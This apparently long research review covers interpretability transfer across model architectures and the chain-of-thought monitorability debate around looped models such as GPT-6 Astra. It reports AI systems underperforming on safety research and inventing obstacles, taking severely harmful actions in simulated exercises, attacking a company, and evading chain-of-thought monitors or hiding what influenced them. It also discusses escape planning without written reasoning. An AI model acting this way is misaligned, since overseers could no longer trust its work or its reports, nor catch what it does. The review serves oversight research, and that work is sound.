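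Newer models have improved but are still not reliable. In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the test can't show how they would behave on real systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reports that telling the model in replays that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

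### The unexplained drop in GPT-6 Astra's safety research

OpenAI staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. To find out whether the subject of the work mattered, researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. OpenAI could measure this problem more precisely than it could explain it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

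The matched design makes the result informative. Unfinished work alone could come from difficulty, carelessness or intent. For example, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in tests of four Claude models, but all four sometimes completed tasks only partially, which is hard to interpret without a comparison. In OpenAI's experiment, difficulty should affect both versions equally, so the difference between 16% and 10% must be related to how the model responded to the stated purpose.

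OpenAI also found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. It did not find the exact cause. The doubts may have led the model to hold back, or training may have rewarded plausible excuses in general, with the doubts only determining when the model used them. Allowing the model to refuse openly might solve most of the problem if the doubts were responsible, but if training had rewarded excuses, the same behaviour could appear in any work the model had some reason to avoid.

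General interpretability might help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 is a reason not to expect too much from current tools. Astra's case may be easier in one respect, because the gap grew during training. Researchers could compare the model's activations with those of earlier versions that had a smaller gap, as Anthropic did when it looked for changes in Sonnet 4.5. Earlier versions would also differ in many unrelated ways, so researchers would still need to alter the candidate features and see whether the gap closed.

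Black-box experiments could also make progress, for instance by addressing the model's ethical doubts in the prompt or offering it an open way to decline. Researchers would have to account for the model often recognising tests. According to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests of Astra much less informative. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade chain-of-thought monitors when researchers instructed it to, although OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning.

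Training Astra until its scores on the two kinds of task matched would be quick, but *Teaching Claude Why* gives reason not to rely on that. The gap might close on those tasks and persist on others, and OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed the behaviour.

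## Whether findings carry over between models and architectures

A trained probe may work directly on a further-trained copy of the same model. If a new model's activations have a different number of dimensions, the old probe won't fit, and a team has to train a new one with the same method. Transfer studies therefore test trained tools as well as the methods and findings behind them. They cover four levels of difference from the original model: a further-trained copy, a larger or newer model of the same family, a model from another family, and a model with another architecture.

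### Further training of the same model

SAEs trained on a model mostly still work after pruning, a small change that sets some of the model's weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies the official SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight Google model, to pruned copies of the model. On the original model, the SAE leaves 1.1% of the variation in the activations unexplained. With half the weights removed, this rises to 2.4% if the pruning method takes into account how active each weight's input is, and to 7.7% if it only removes the smallest weights. In Gemma 2, the SAE leaves 26.7% unexplained even on the original model, so its own flaws matter more than moderate pruning does.

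Fine-tuning changes more, but mainly in the last layers. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over many steps. They trained SAEs on the base model and inserted them into the instruction-tuned version. At five of the six layers tested, these SAEs disturbed the model's predictions no more than SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version did. At the deepest layer, they disturbed predictions much more. Narrow training may change even less. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of SAE features.

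*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses frozen SAEs to track what four kinds of fine-tuning change in Gemma 3 1B. Because the SAEs stay the same, any change in their output must come from the model. But frozen SAEs have no features for concepts the model learned during fine-tuning, so they may spread those concepts over existing features or miss them. This makes them least reliable for an auditor looking for flaws that fine-tuning introduced.

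These results are only indirect evidence about probes and steering directions. Reconstruction error averages over the whole activation, so an SAE could still explain 98% of the variation after the one direction a probe uses has moved. Retraining a probe takes little effort if the team has kept its labelled examples, which may stay useful longer than any other part of the work. Ordinary fine-tuning is also weak evidence about a harder case, in which developers train a model until a probe stops detecting a problem.

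### Larger and newer models of the same family

Findings about behaviour can fail to carry over even between models from one company. For example, findings about resistance to shutdown did not carry over between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its Codex models.

Methods seem less sensitive to size. Cammarata reports similar results on how readable neurons are in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details for a companion paper. Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens on Claude, and researchers have since tried it on two Qwen models of very different sizes.

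### The Jacobian lens, from Claude to Qwen

Anthropic introduced this lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The idea is to calculate how a tiny change to an activation *h* at layer ℓ would affect the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. For tiny changes this relationship is a matrix, called the Jacobian. Averaging it over many token positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

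J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual final step, in which *W_U* converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging across prompts separates this general tendency from how the model is using the concept in any one prompt. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J_ℓ* and treats every layer as if it were the last, which produces nonsense in the earlier layers.

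Anthropic asked Neel Nanda for a public review, and in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* he reports that he and two students replicated several of the paper's experiments on Qwen3.6-27B with only 25 prompts. A coding agent did the job fairly well from the paper alone. In Anthropic's own tests, ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000, and even one gave respectable results. Nanda's group also tried the lens on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. This took about an hour on eight H200 chips with four prompts and seemed to work, though they did not check it thoroughly.

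The replication also covered a change of architecture. The smaller model uses attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, according to its model card, *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that keeps a fixed-size running state. The lens needed no adjustment, because it treats everything after the chosen layer as one function and calculates that function's slope.

One finding carried over less cleanly than the method. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model presumably has to identify France before it can answer Paris. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the representation of the intermediate concept (here, France) for another had much more effect than swapping that of the answer, which suggests that Claude reasons through the country. In Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda examined.

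Each model still needs its own lens. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains lenses fitted separately for eight models. A lens can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so its results also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, such as "what does it mean". Nanda's group found these tokens in the activations for ambiguous sentences, and steering against them made the model worse at working out the context. The group suspects that English-language models have similar concepts that the lens can't show.

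A lens that works on a new model may not be useful there. A commenter on the review used a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts. That lead was smaller than the commenter had required in advance.

### Whether different networks learn the same representations

If all capable networks came to represent the world in the same way, findings about one would be a good guide to the others. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening, and suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more alike. For example, if a language model places two captions close together, a vision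 model tends to place the matching pictures close together too.

Researchers can't compare activations from two models number by number, because the dimensions don't correspond. They can give both models the same *n* items and compare the relationships between them. One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, lists each item's *k* closest neighbours in each model and calculates the average overlap between the lists. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 items. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement at once:

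CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

*X* and *Y* contain the two models' activations, with one row per item and each column's average subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations match except for rotation and overall size. Unrelated random activations still score roughly d/(n + d), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the number of dimensions in each model. For 1,000 items, that is 0.09 with 100 dimensions and 0.5 with 1,000.

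Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider models can look more alike by chance. Deeper models can too, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 144.

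To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one model so that the pairing becomes meaningless, then repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that shuffled scores rarely exceed. A real score *s* then becomes

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. There was still agreement, even between vision and language models, about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

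Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges no consensus on what networks converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures that kept their trend differ from the others in both scale and what they compare. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflicting conclusions to different criteria for calling two representations aligned, and concludes that training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

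*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) supports this last point. It compared SAE features from two diffusion language models, MDLM and SEDD, that have the same architecture and training data but different training objectives. The features had an average cosine similarity of 0.08, where 1 means identical directions. The similarity was 0.15 between MDLM and a model 64 times larger, with a different architecture but the same type of objective. Both similarities are low, but the difference between them suggests that a new way of training could disrupt old findings more than a new architecture.

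If two models represent the same concepts as close together, that is encouraging but limited evidence that findings will transfer between them. For example, if both place threats close to insults, a set of labelled examples that worked for training a probe on one model will probably work for the other. The original probe won't work on the second model, because it relies on a direction specific to the first. Average agreement scores over ordinary pictures and sentences also don't show whether two models represent something rare, such as an intention to deceive, in similar ways.

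### Recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV. Both are recurrent designs that have no standard attention and compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. For steering, they used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as whether the model would consent to being changed. They found the steering direction for each behaviour by comparing answers that showed it with answers that didn't.

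They also tested the tuned lens, which trains a small linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth.

The probe experiment is the closest to a safety problem. The team fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, to answer wrongly when "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They trained probes on easy questions containing "Alice" and tested whether the probes could recover the true answers to hard questions containing "Bob".

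| Test | BTLM (transformer) | Mamba (recurrent) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: largest change in the probability of any behaviour | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression probe (AUROC) | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Difference-in-means probe (AUROC) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Detecting that "Bob" questions are unusual (AUROC, range over methods) | 0.81–0.85 | 0.76–0.82 |

The team had to retrain everything for each model but did not have to adapt the recipes to the architecture. They could also steer Mamba and RWKV through the running state, which transformers don't have, though combining this with ordinary steering added only a little. The weaknesses carried over too. In both of the smaller models, steering hardly affected flattery or refusal, and most probes did little better than chance on two arithmetic tasks.

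Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, examined whether transformers and Mamba models learn the same features. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and on a Mamba model of similar size. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and training order, and 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. The change of architecture therefore lowered the correlation little compared with the inconsistency of the SAEs themselves.

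This comparison may somewhat overstate how similar the models' features are. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match, although searching for matches to Mamba's features in Pythia led to the same conclusion. The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those for single words, punctuation and digits. Complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and the features that most interest safety researchers are likely to be complex.

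Mamba continues a repeated sequence "A B" with an algorithm similar to the one transformers use, but its circuit has different components. It has no attention heads and so no induction heads. Instead, a component that mixes neighbouring tokens combines A and B, and one layer stores the result in its running state until the second A retrieves it. Mamba stores the result one token later than it needs to, and Wang and colleagues don't know why. The resemblance is not entirely independent evidence that algorithms carry over between architectures, because research on induction heads had already influenced the design of state space models.

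### Hybrid models

Few recent designs abandon attention entirely. Hybrids keep some attention layers and make the rest recurrent, so the division of labour found in transformers may not carry over to them.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) tested twelve hybrid and ordinary models on questions that require two steps. For example, a prompt might state that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then ask where the ball is. The researchers copied the activation at the last token into a different story, where looking up Alice would lead to one place and looking up the position of the original fact would lead to another. The model's answer therefore showed whether the activation contained Alice's name or the fact's position.

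In transformers, a small number of attention heads does this kind of lookup, and the same was largely true of the hybrids. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the lookup that turned "Alice" into an answer, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. In four of the seven hybrids tested, recurrent layers could also look up facts after the last attention layer, and neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids did this. Writing a different fact into those layers' memory multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Someone relying on what is known about transformers would have been right to look at attention first, but in some hybrids would have missed the recurrent layers' part in the lookup.

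In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 read a text, then deleted either the attention memory or the recurrent state. With attention alone, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact facts, and with recurrence alone they kept none. The language of the answer survived in 70–80% of cases with recurrence alone, but in 1% with attention alone. The persona a model had been told to adopt also depended on the recurrent state.

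The two studies seem to disagree about whether recurrent layers can retrieve facts. They used different models and interventions. Kale and colleagues swapped in activations that the model had produced itself, because deleting a component can leave a model in a state it would never normally reach. If Afendulev and colleagues are right about personas, tools that examine only attention could miss something very important for safety.

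### Diffusion models

Because a diffusion model revises all positions in parallel, researchers have to decide when to intervene and which tokens to examine. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on masked and visible tokens and applied steering at each of 30 steps. The features were readable, and steering in the deepest layers balanced effect and fluency much better than in comparable ordinary models, though it did slightly worse at one middle layer. Some of the gain may have come from steering the diffusion models repeatedly but the ordinary ones in only a single pass. Dream, one of the diffusion models, also began as an ordinary language model, so it is not a fully independent test.

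Zhou and colleagues found that repeating the same intervention at every step made the text worse, especially when they steered several properties at once. They used SAEs to track when each property emerged. In MDLM, half of the change in topic features had happened 2% of the way through, while sentiment features didn't reach that point until 23%. In Dream, all the properties emerged near the end. When the researchers concentrated the steering on the steps where a property was forming, they consistently got a better balance of control and quality across seven tasks and four models.

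### Does simplicity predict transfer?

On this evidence, quick methods have carried over between models more easily than elaborate ones. Steering, probes and lenses worked on recurrent or partly recurrent models with little or no change. SAEs take a lot of compute to train for each model, and using them on diffusion models required new decisions about how to train the SAEs. Circuits have to be worked out again for each model, and researchers would probably have to redesign Anthropic's circuit tracing for recurrent layers, because it relies on attention patterns, which those layers don't have.

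How little a method assumes about the parts that change may be a better predictor of whether it carries over than how simple it is. Comparing individual neurons is simpler than training SAEs, yet Wang and colleagues (2024) found almost no matching neurons between Pythia and Mamba, while the SAE features matched well. Steering equally at every step is simpler than following a schedule, but it harmed diffusion models. Steering, probes, lenses and SAEs usually work on the residual stream, which transformers, Mamba, RWKV and the hybrids all have. Paulo and colleagues note that the tuned lens requires only a particular kind of residual layer. Steering also assumed that a model writes its text in one pass. Diffusion models don't, so steering had to be adapted to their multiple steps.

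Understanding how models work helped with such repairs. Zhou and colleagues designed their schedule by studying how features develop, and Wang and colleagues knew what to look for in Mamba because others had explained induction in transformers. This supports part of Gao's case for general understanding, although nobody has measured how much time such understanding saves. The comparison is also biased towards quick methods, because researchers can easily try them on many models and seldom publish the attempts that fail.

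These results are relevant to the transfer parameter *t* in the decision model, but they don't measure it. Steering is three quarters as strong in Mamba, but that doesn't mean three quarters of the earlier research kept its value. The illustrative *t* of 0.1 for fast work looks low for general methods like steering, though it is more plausible for findings about how one model behaves.

There is less evidence that findings carry over between architectures that differ more. The largest fully recurrent model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues' feature comparison used models of about 160 million or fewer. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Every architecture tested here also learns from text and produces tokens, so the tests cover only a small part of what might change in future systems. Nanda suspects that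 methods which translate activations into words may fail on models trained heavily to reason in vectors, because their representations could drift away from human language. Researchers can partly test this on models with recurrent depth, which can do more reasoning before they write anything.

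## The move to recurrent depth in 2026 as a test case

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues thought the form of models that reason in vectors was still too uncertain to study them productively. Nine months later, The Information reported that OpenAI had taken a step towards such models by using recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Researchers measured some of the effects of this change within weeks, so we can compare what each side expected with what happened.

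### How a looped transformer works

A standard transformer passes each token through its layers once. To name the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*, the model has to retrieve Mary Shelley before it can retrieve her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft. If the layers that supply the second fact come before the layers that supply the first, the model can't combine them in one pass. Copies of each fact in several layers would help, but the chance that they lie in a usable order falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If the model first writes "Mary Shelley", the next pass can use the name from the first layer onwards.

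A looped transformer gets a similar benefit without writing:

1. The model turns the token into activations, and in some designs passes them through a few ordinary layers.
2. A block of layers revises the activations.
3. The revised activations go back to the start of the same block, which revises them again using the same weights.
4. After a number of passes, the model converts the activations into a prediction of the next token.

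On the second pass, the model can use a name it found on the first, even if the layers that use the name come before the layers that find it. The loop also preserves more information than writing out a token does, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the activations contain thousands of numbers.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the number of layers that a token effectively passes through as

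L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

where *L_fixed* is the number of layers that run once, *L_loop* is the number in the repeated block, and *T* is the number of passes. For example, ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, which gives an effective depth of 192. The company has to store only 48 layers' worth of weights, so looping can get more reasoning out of a small model.

Looping raises the limit on unwritten reasoning but does not remove it. After the last pass, the model still has to choose a token, and only that token goes back to the first layer. Later tokens can read earlier activations through attention, but this doesn't let them take more steps in a row. A different design feeds activations back in place of the next written token, so a model could in principle reason indefinitely without producing any text. Safety researchers call this kind of reasoning, which people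 can't reliably read, "neuralese".

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

The Information's article appeared on 1 September 2026 and relied on an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

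Several experts interviewed for *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy its technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave a recent example of why readable reasoning matters. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

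OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised more details later. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra uses recurrence. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from neuralese. But depth limits only how many steps a model can take in a row, and a better-trained model may do more in each step.

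Pachocki also thought that chain-of-thought monitoring would become harder whatever the architecture. Five days after the report, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes, none of which was looping. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, so it is harder to keep the reasoning itself free of training pressure. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

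People on both sides had expected something like this. Pachocki, Nanda and Shah co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which called the method a fragile opportunity in its title. That November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) listed four ways the method could fail, including a shift towards reasoning in activations. If the method was bound to fail eventually, researchers were right not to depend on it alone. Bringing the failure forward can still do harm, because even one more year of readable reasoning could help people catch problems and develop replacements. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had recommended that developers evaluate and report how easy their models are to monitor. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice turns this into a report to the EU's AI Office.

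### How much Astra can do without writing

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning with a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon. They forbid the model to reason in text and find the task length, measured by how long people need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, some of the human times come from existing records, some come from small trials with a calculator, pen and paper, and the rest are estimated by Claude Opus 4.7.

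On 7 September, researchers ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from an earlier study, *Think Fast*. They told it to answer immediately, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its no-CoT time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. It also cites a 30-minute estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tested only mathematics. *Think Fast* had used data up to April 2026 to predict that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

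The estimate is rough because the tests were too easy. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so fitting the usual curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours on the short-answer tasks, with almost no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low. All these horizons are the task lengths at which Astra succeeds half the time. For 80% success, the horizon with the imaginary benchmarks was about a minute and a half.

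The raw scores don't depend on these assumptions. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and gained 19.5 percentage points on average.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
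| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| A-level multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Encoding hidden messages | 74% | 75% |

Many of the largest gains were on tasks that require several steps in a row, as one would expect from a looped model. But Sudoku also requires many steps and hardly improved, while the science questions, which depend more on knowledge, improved by 25 points.

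Astra could also use text unrelated to a problem to help solve it. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, its score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. The extra tokens gave the model more positions at which to compute, but a monitor that reads only the text would see the numbers and not that computation.

Commenters disagreed about how dangerous this is. One commenter thought that in just four minutes a person could consider whether to escape and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another believed that competent companies could still monitor a model with a horizon of 15 to 60 minutes, because it couldn't plan an escape or evade good monitors in that time, but was alarmed by the trend. The danger depends largely on whether a model can carry a plan from one token to the next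 without writing any of it down, which a time horizon for single answers doesn't measure.

### Two proxies and four causes

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which tracked two proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. The first, no-CoT capability, is what the model can do without written reasoning. The second, CoT controllability, is the model's ability to reshape or obscure its written reasoning when it knows that someone is monitoring it. OpenAI had already studied CoT controllability in March.

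Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased one proxy, no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models could increase another, controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

Both proxies measure what a model could do, but a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect for this task. They are still useful warnings, because a monitor has to work when a model has a reason to hide something. UK AISI tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

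### Separating looping from better pretraining

Astra differs from GPT-5.5 in more than its reported architecture, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of looping. The cleanest evidence comes from a much smaller model. On 20 November, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion parameters and runs its middle layers three times per token. The company also released a research model that lets people vary the number of passes without changing the pretraining.

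The research model's time horizon without chain of thought rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) also reports that the model's score on a test of step-by-step reasoning kept rising up to ten passes, twice as many as it had used in training. Its scores on tests of factual knowledge did not improve, because looping adds steps without adding room to store facts. With more passes, the chain of thought became shorter but stayed legible, and scores on sabotage tests did not trend upward.

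The loop in Inkling 2 Mini is fairly small. The model uses 3.4 billion parameters for each token, or 5.4 billion if repeated use counts each time. If *a* billion of them run once and *b* billion run three times, then

a + b = 3.4 and a + 3b = 5.4

so *b* is 1. Less than a third of the parameters in use belong to the loop, and the extra passes increase the computation per token by about 60%.

Three passes multiplied the research model's horizon by 2.3. If looping did the same for Astra, and Astra's horizon rose from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40, then other changes multiplied it by a further 2 to 6. Looping would then explain roughly a third to a half of the improvement, measured in doublings. This estimate is rough because looping may help a large model more or less than a small one, and a model trained to work with several passes may do worse with one pass than an ordinary model would.

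A different approach is to ask how much unwritten reasoning to expect from pretraining alone. Perplexity is a measure of how well a base model predicts text, and is calculated from the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely tokens. draganover's post of 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), collected evidence that models with lower perplexity can reliably do more work without writing down their reasoning. The evidence includes 25 open-weight models, according to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. draganover estimates that an internal OpenAI model has a horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) and that horizons will reach an hour in 2027 if the trend continues.

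Astra did better than its perplexity would predict. OpenAI's published trend line includes Astra, which makes Astra look ordinary. In the post's version of the line, fitted only to earlier models, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. So something besides perplexity increased the unwritten reasoning of these models. Looping is the obvious candidate, but their later training presumably changed too, and even a small gap can equal many standard deviations when the earlier models lie close to the line.

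Both kinds of evidence suggest that looping and better pretraining each contributed. If companies agreed not to use looped transformers, they would slow the growth of unwritten reasoning but not stop it. If they agreed to hold perplexity steady, they could still increase unwritten reasoning by changing the architecture. draganover wants every leading developer to publish the relationship between its models' perplexity and their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

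### Whether looped models hide more

A model that can reason silently doesn't necessarily write less honestly. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested this by giving models a question together with the right answer, presented as the user's guess. If the guess influenced the model, an honest chain of thought should mention it. Their score compares how often a monitor notices the guess with how often it must have mattered:

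score = min(share of correct answers in which the monitor flags the guess / R, 1)

R = (accuracy with the guess − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the guess

For example, if accuracy is 80% with the guess and 40% without it, at least half of the correct answers depended on the guess. If the monitor flags it in 30% of correct answers, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

The team ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight passes. In some runs, they told the model to conceal what had influenced it. Under that instruction, going from four passes to eight reduced the smaller model's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. On the other five tasks, the scores stayed fairly stable. In some examples, the models with more passes treated the guess as an independent check on their answer, or left it out.

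Ouro's developers trained it with four passes, so running it with eight takes it outside the conditions it was trained for. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, found that the ordinary Ouro models predict text best after three or four passes and then get worse, and that the versions trained to reason get worse with almost every pass. Some of the lower scores might therefore come from slight damage to the model's performance, rather than from the extra passes giving it more room to hide its reasons. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the drop and changes in accuracy, which counts against damage as the explanation but doesn't rule out subtler kinds.

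They also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically less monitorable. The models also differ in their training data and in other ways, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect. Still, its result agrees with those for Inkling 2 Mini, and neither supports the strongest fears about looping at the depths developers have used so far.

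### Which tools still worked

Black-box tests worked on looped models immediately because they don't depend on architecture. The *Think Fast* benchmarks needed longer tasks but no redesign.

Some general knowledge about transformers carried over too. An ordinary transformer goes through recognisable stages between its first layer and its last. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that looped models repeat these stages on every pass, so each pass resembles a whole ordinary model. Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight looped models with up to 3.5 billion parameters and found that attention heads keep the same roles from pass to pass. A researcher who knows what a head does on the first pass can therefore make a good guess about what it does on the third.

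Looping makes it easier to read a model's intermediate predictions. The logit lens often produces nonsense in ordinary models because their output step was never trained on the middle layers. In a looped model, every pass ends at the same point in the network as the last, so researchers can apply the output step after each one. Olszowiec and colleagues did this and found that in most of the models, 76–89% of generated tokens were settled after the first pass. Later passes mainly made the model more confident. This pattern held on harder mathematics problems, which suggests that these small models don't use their loops for long hidden deliberation. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, was an exception. It settled only a third of its tokens on the first pass and needed 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to settle 90%. However, the method shows only the likely next token, and a model's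 activations can represent much else.

The Jacobian lens did worse. It had needed no adjustment for Qwen's recurrent layers, but Qwen passes each token through its layers only once. Olszowiec and colleagues review work that found the lens fails at the boundaries between passes in Ouro and works for only about two passes in Huginn. The lens relies on an average, which may describe a long chain of repeated passes poorly. Researchers would have to fit the lens over shorter stretches of the chain or find another method.

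Experiments that alter a model also need more care. Every pass uses the same weights, so editing a layer's weights changes all the passes. To study the second pass alone, a researcher has to alter only that pass's activations. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that, on two tasks, swapping a single layer damaged a fully looped model considerably more than it damaged comparable models.

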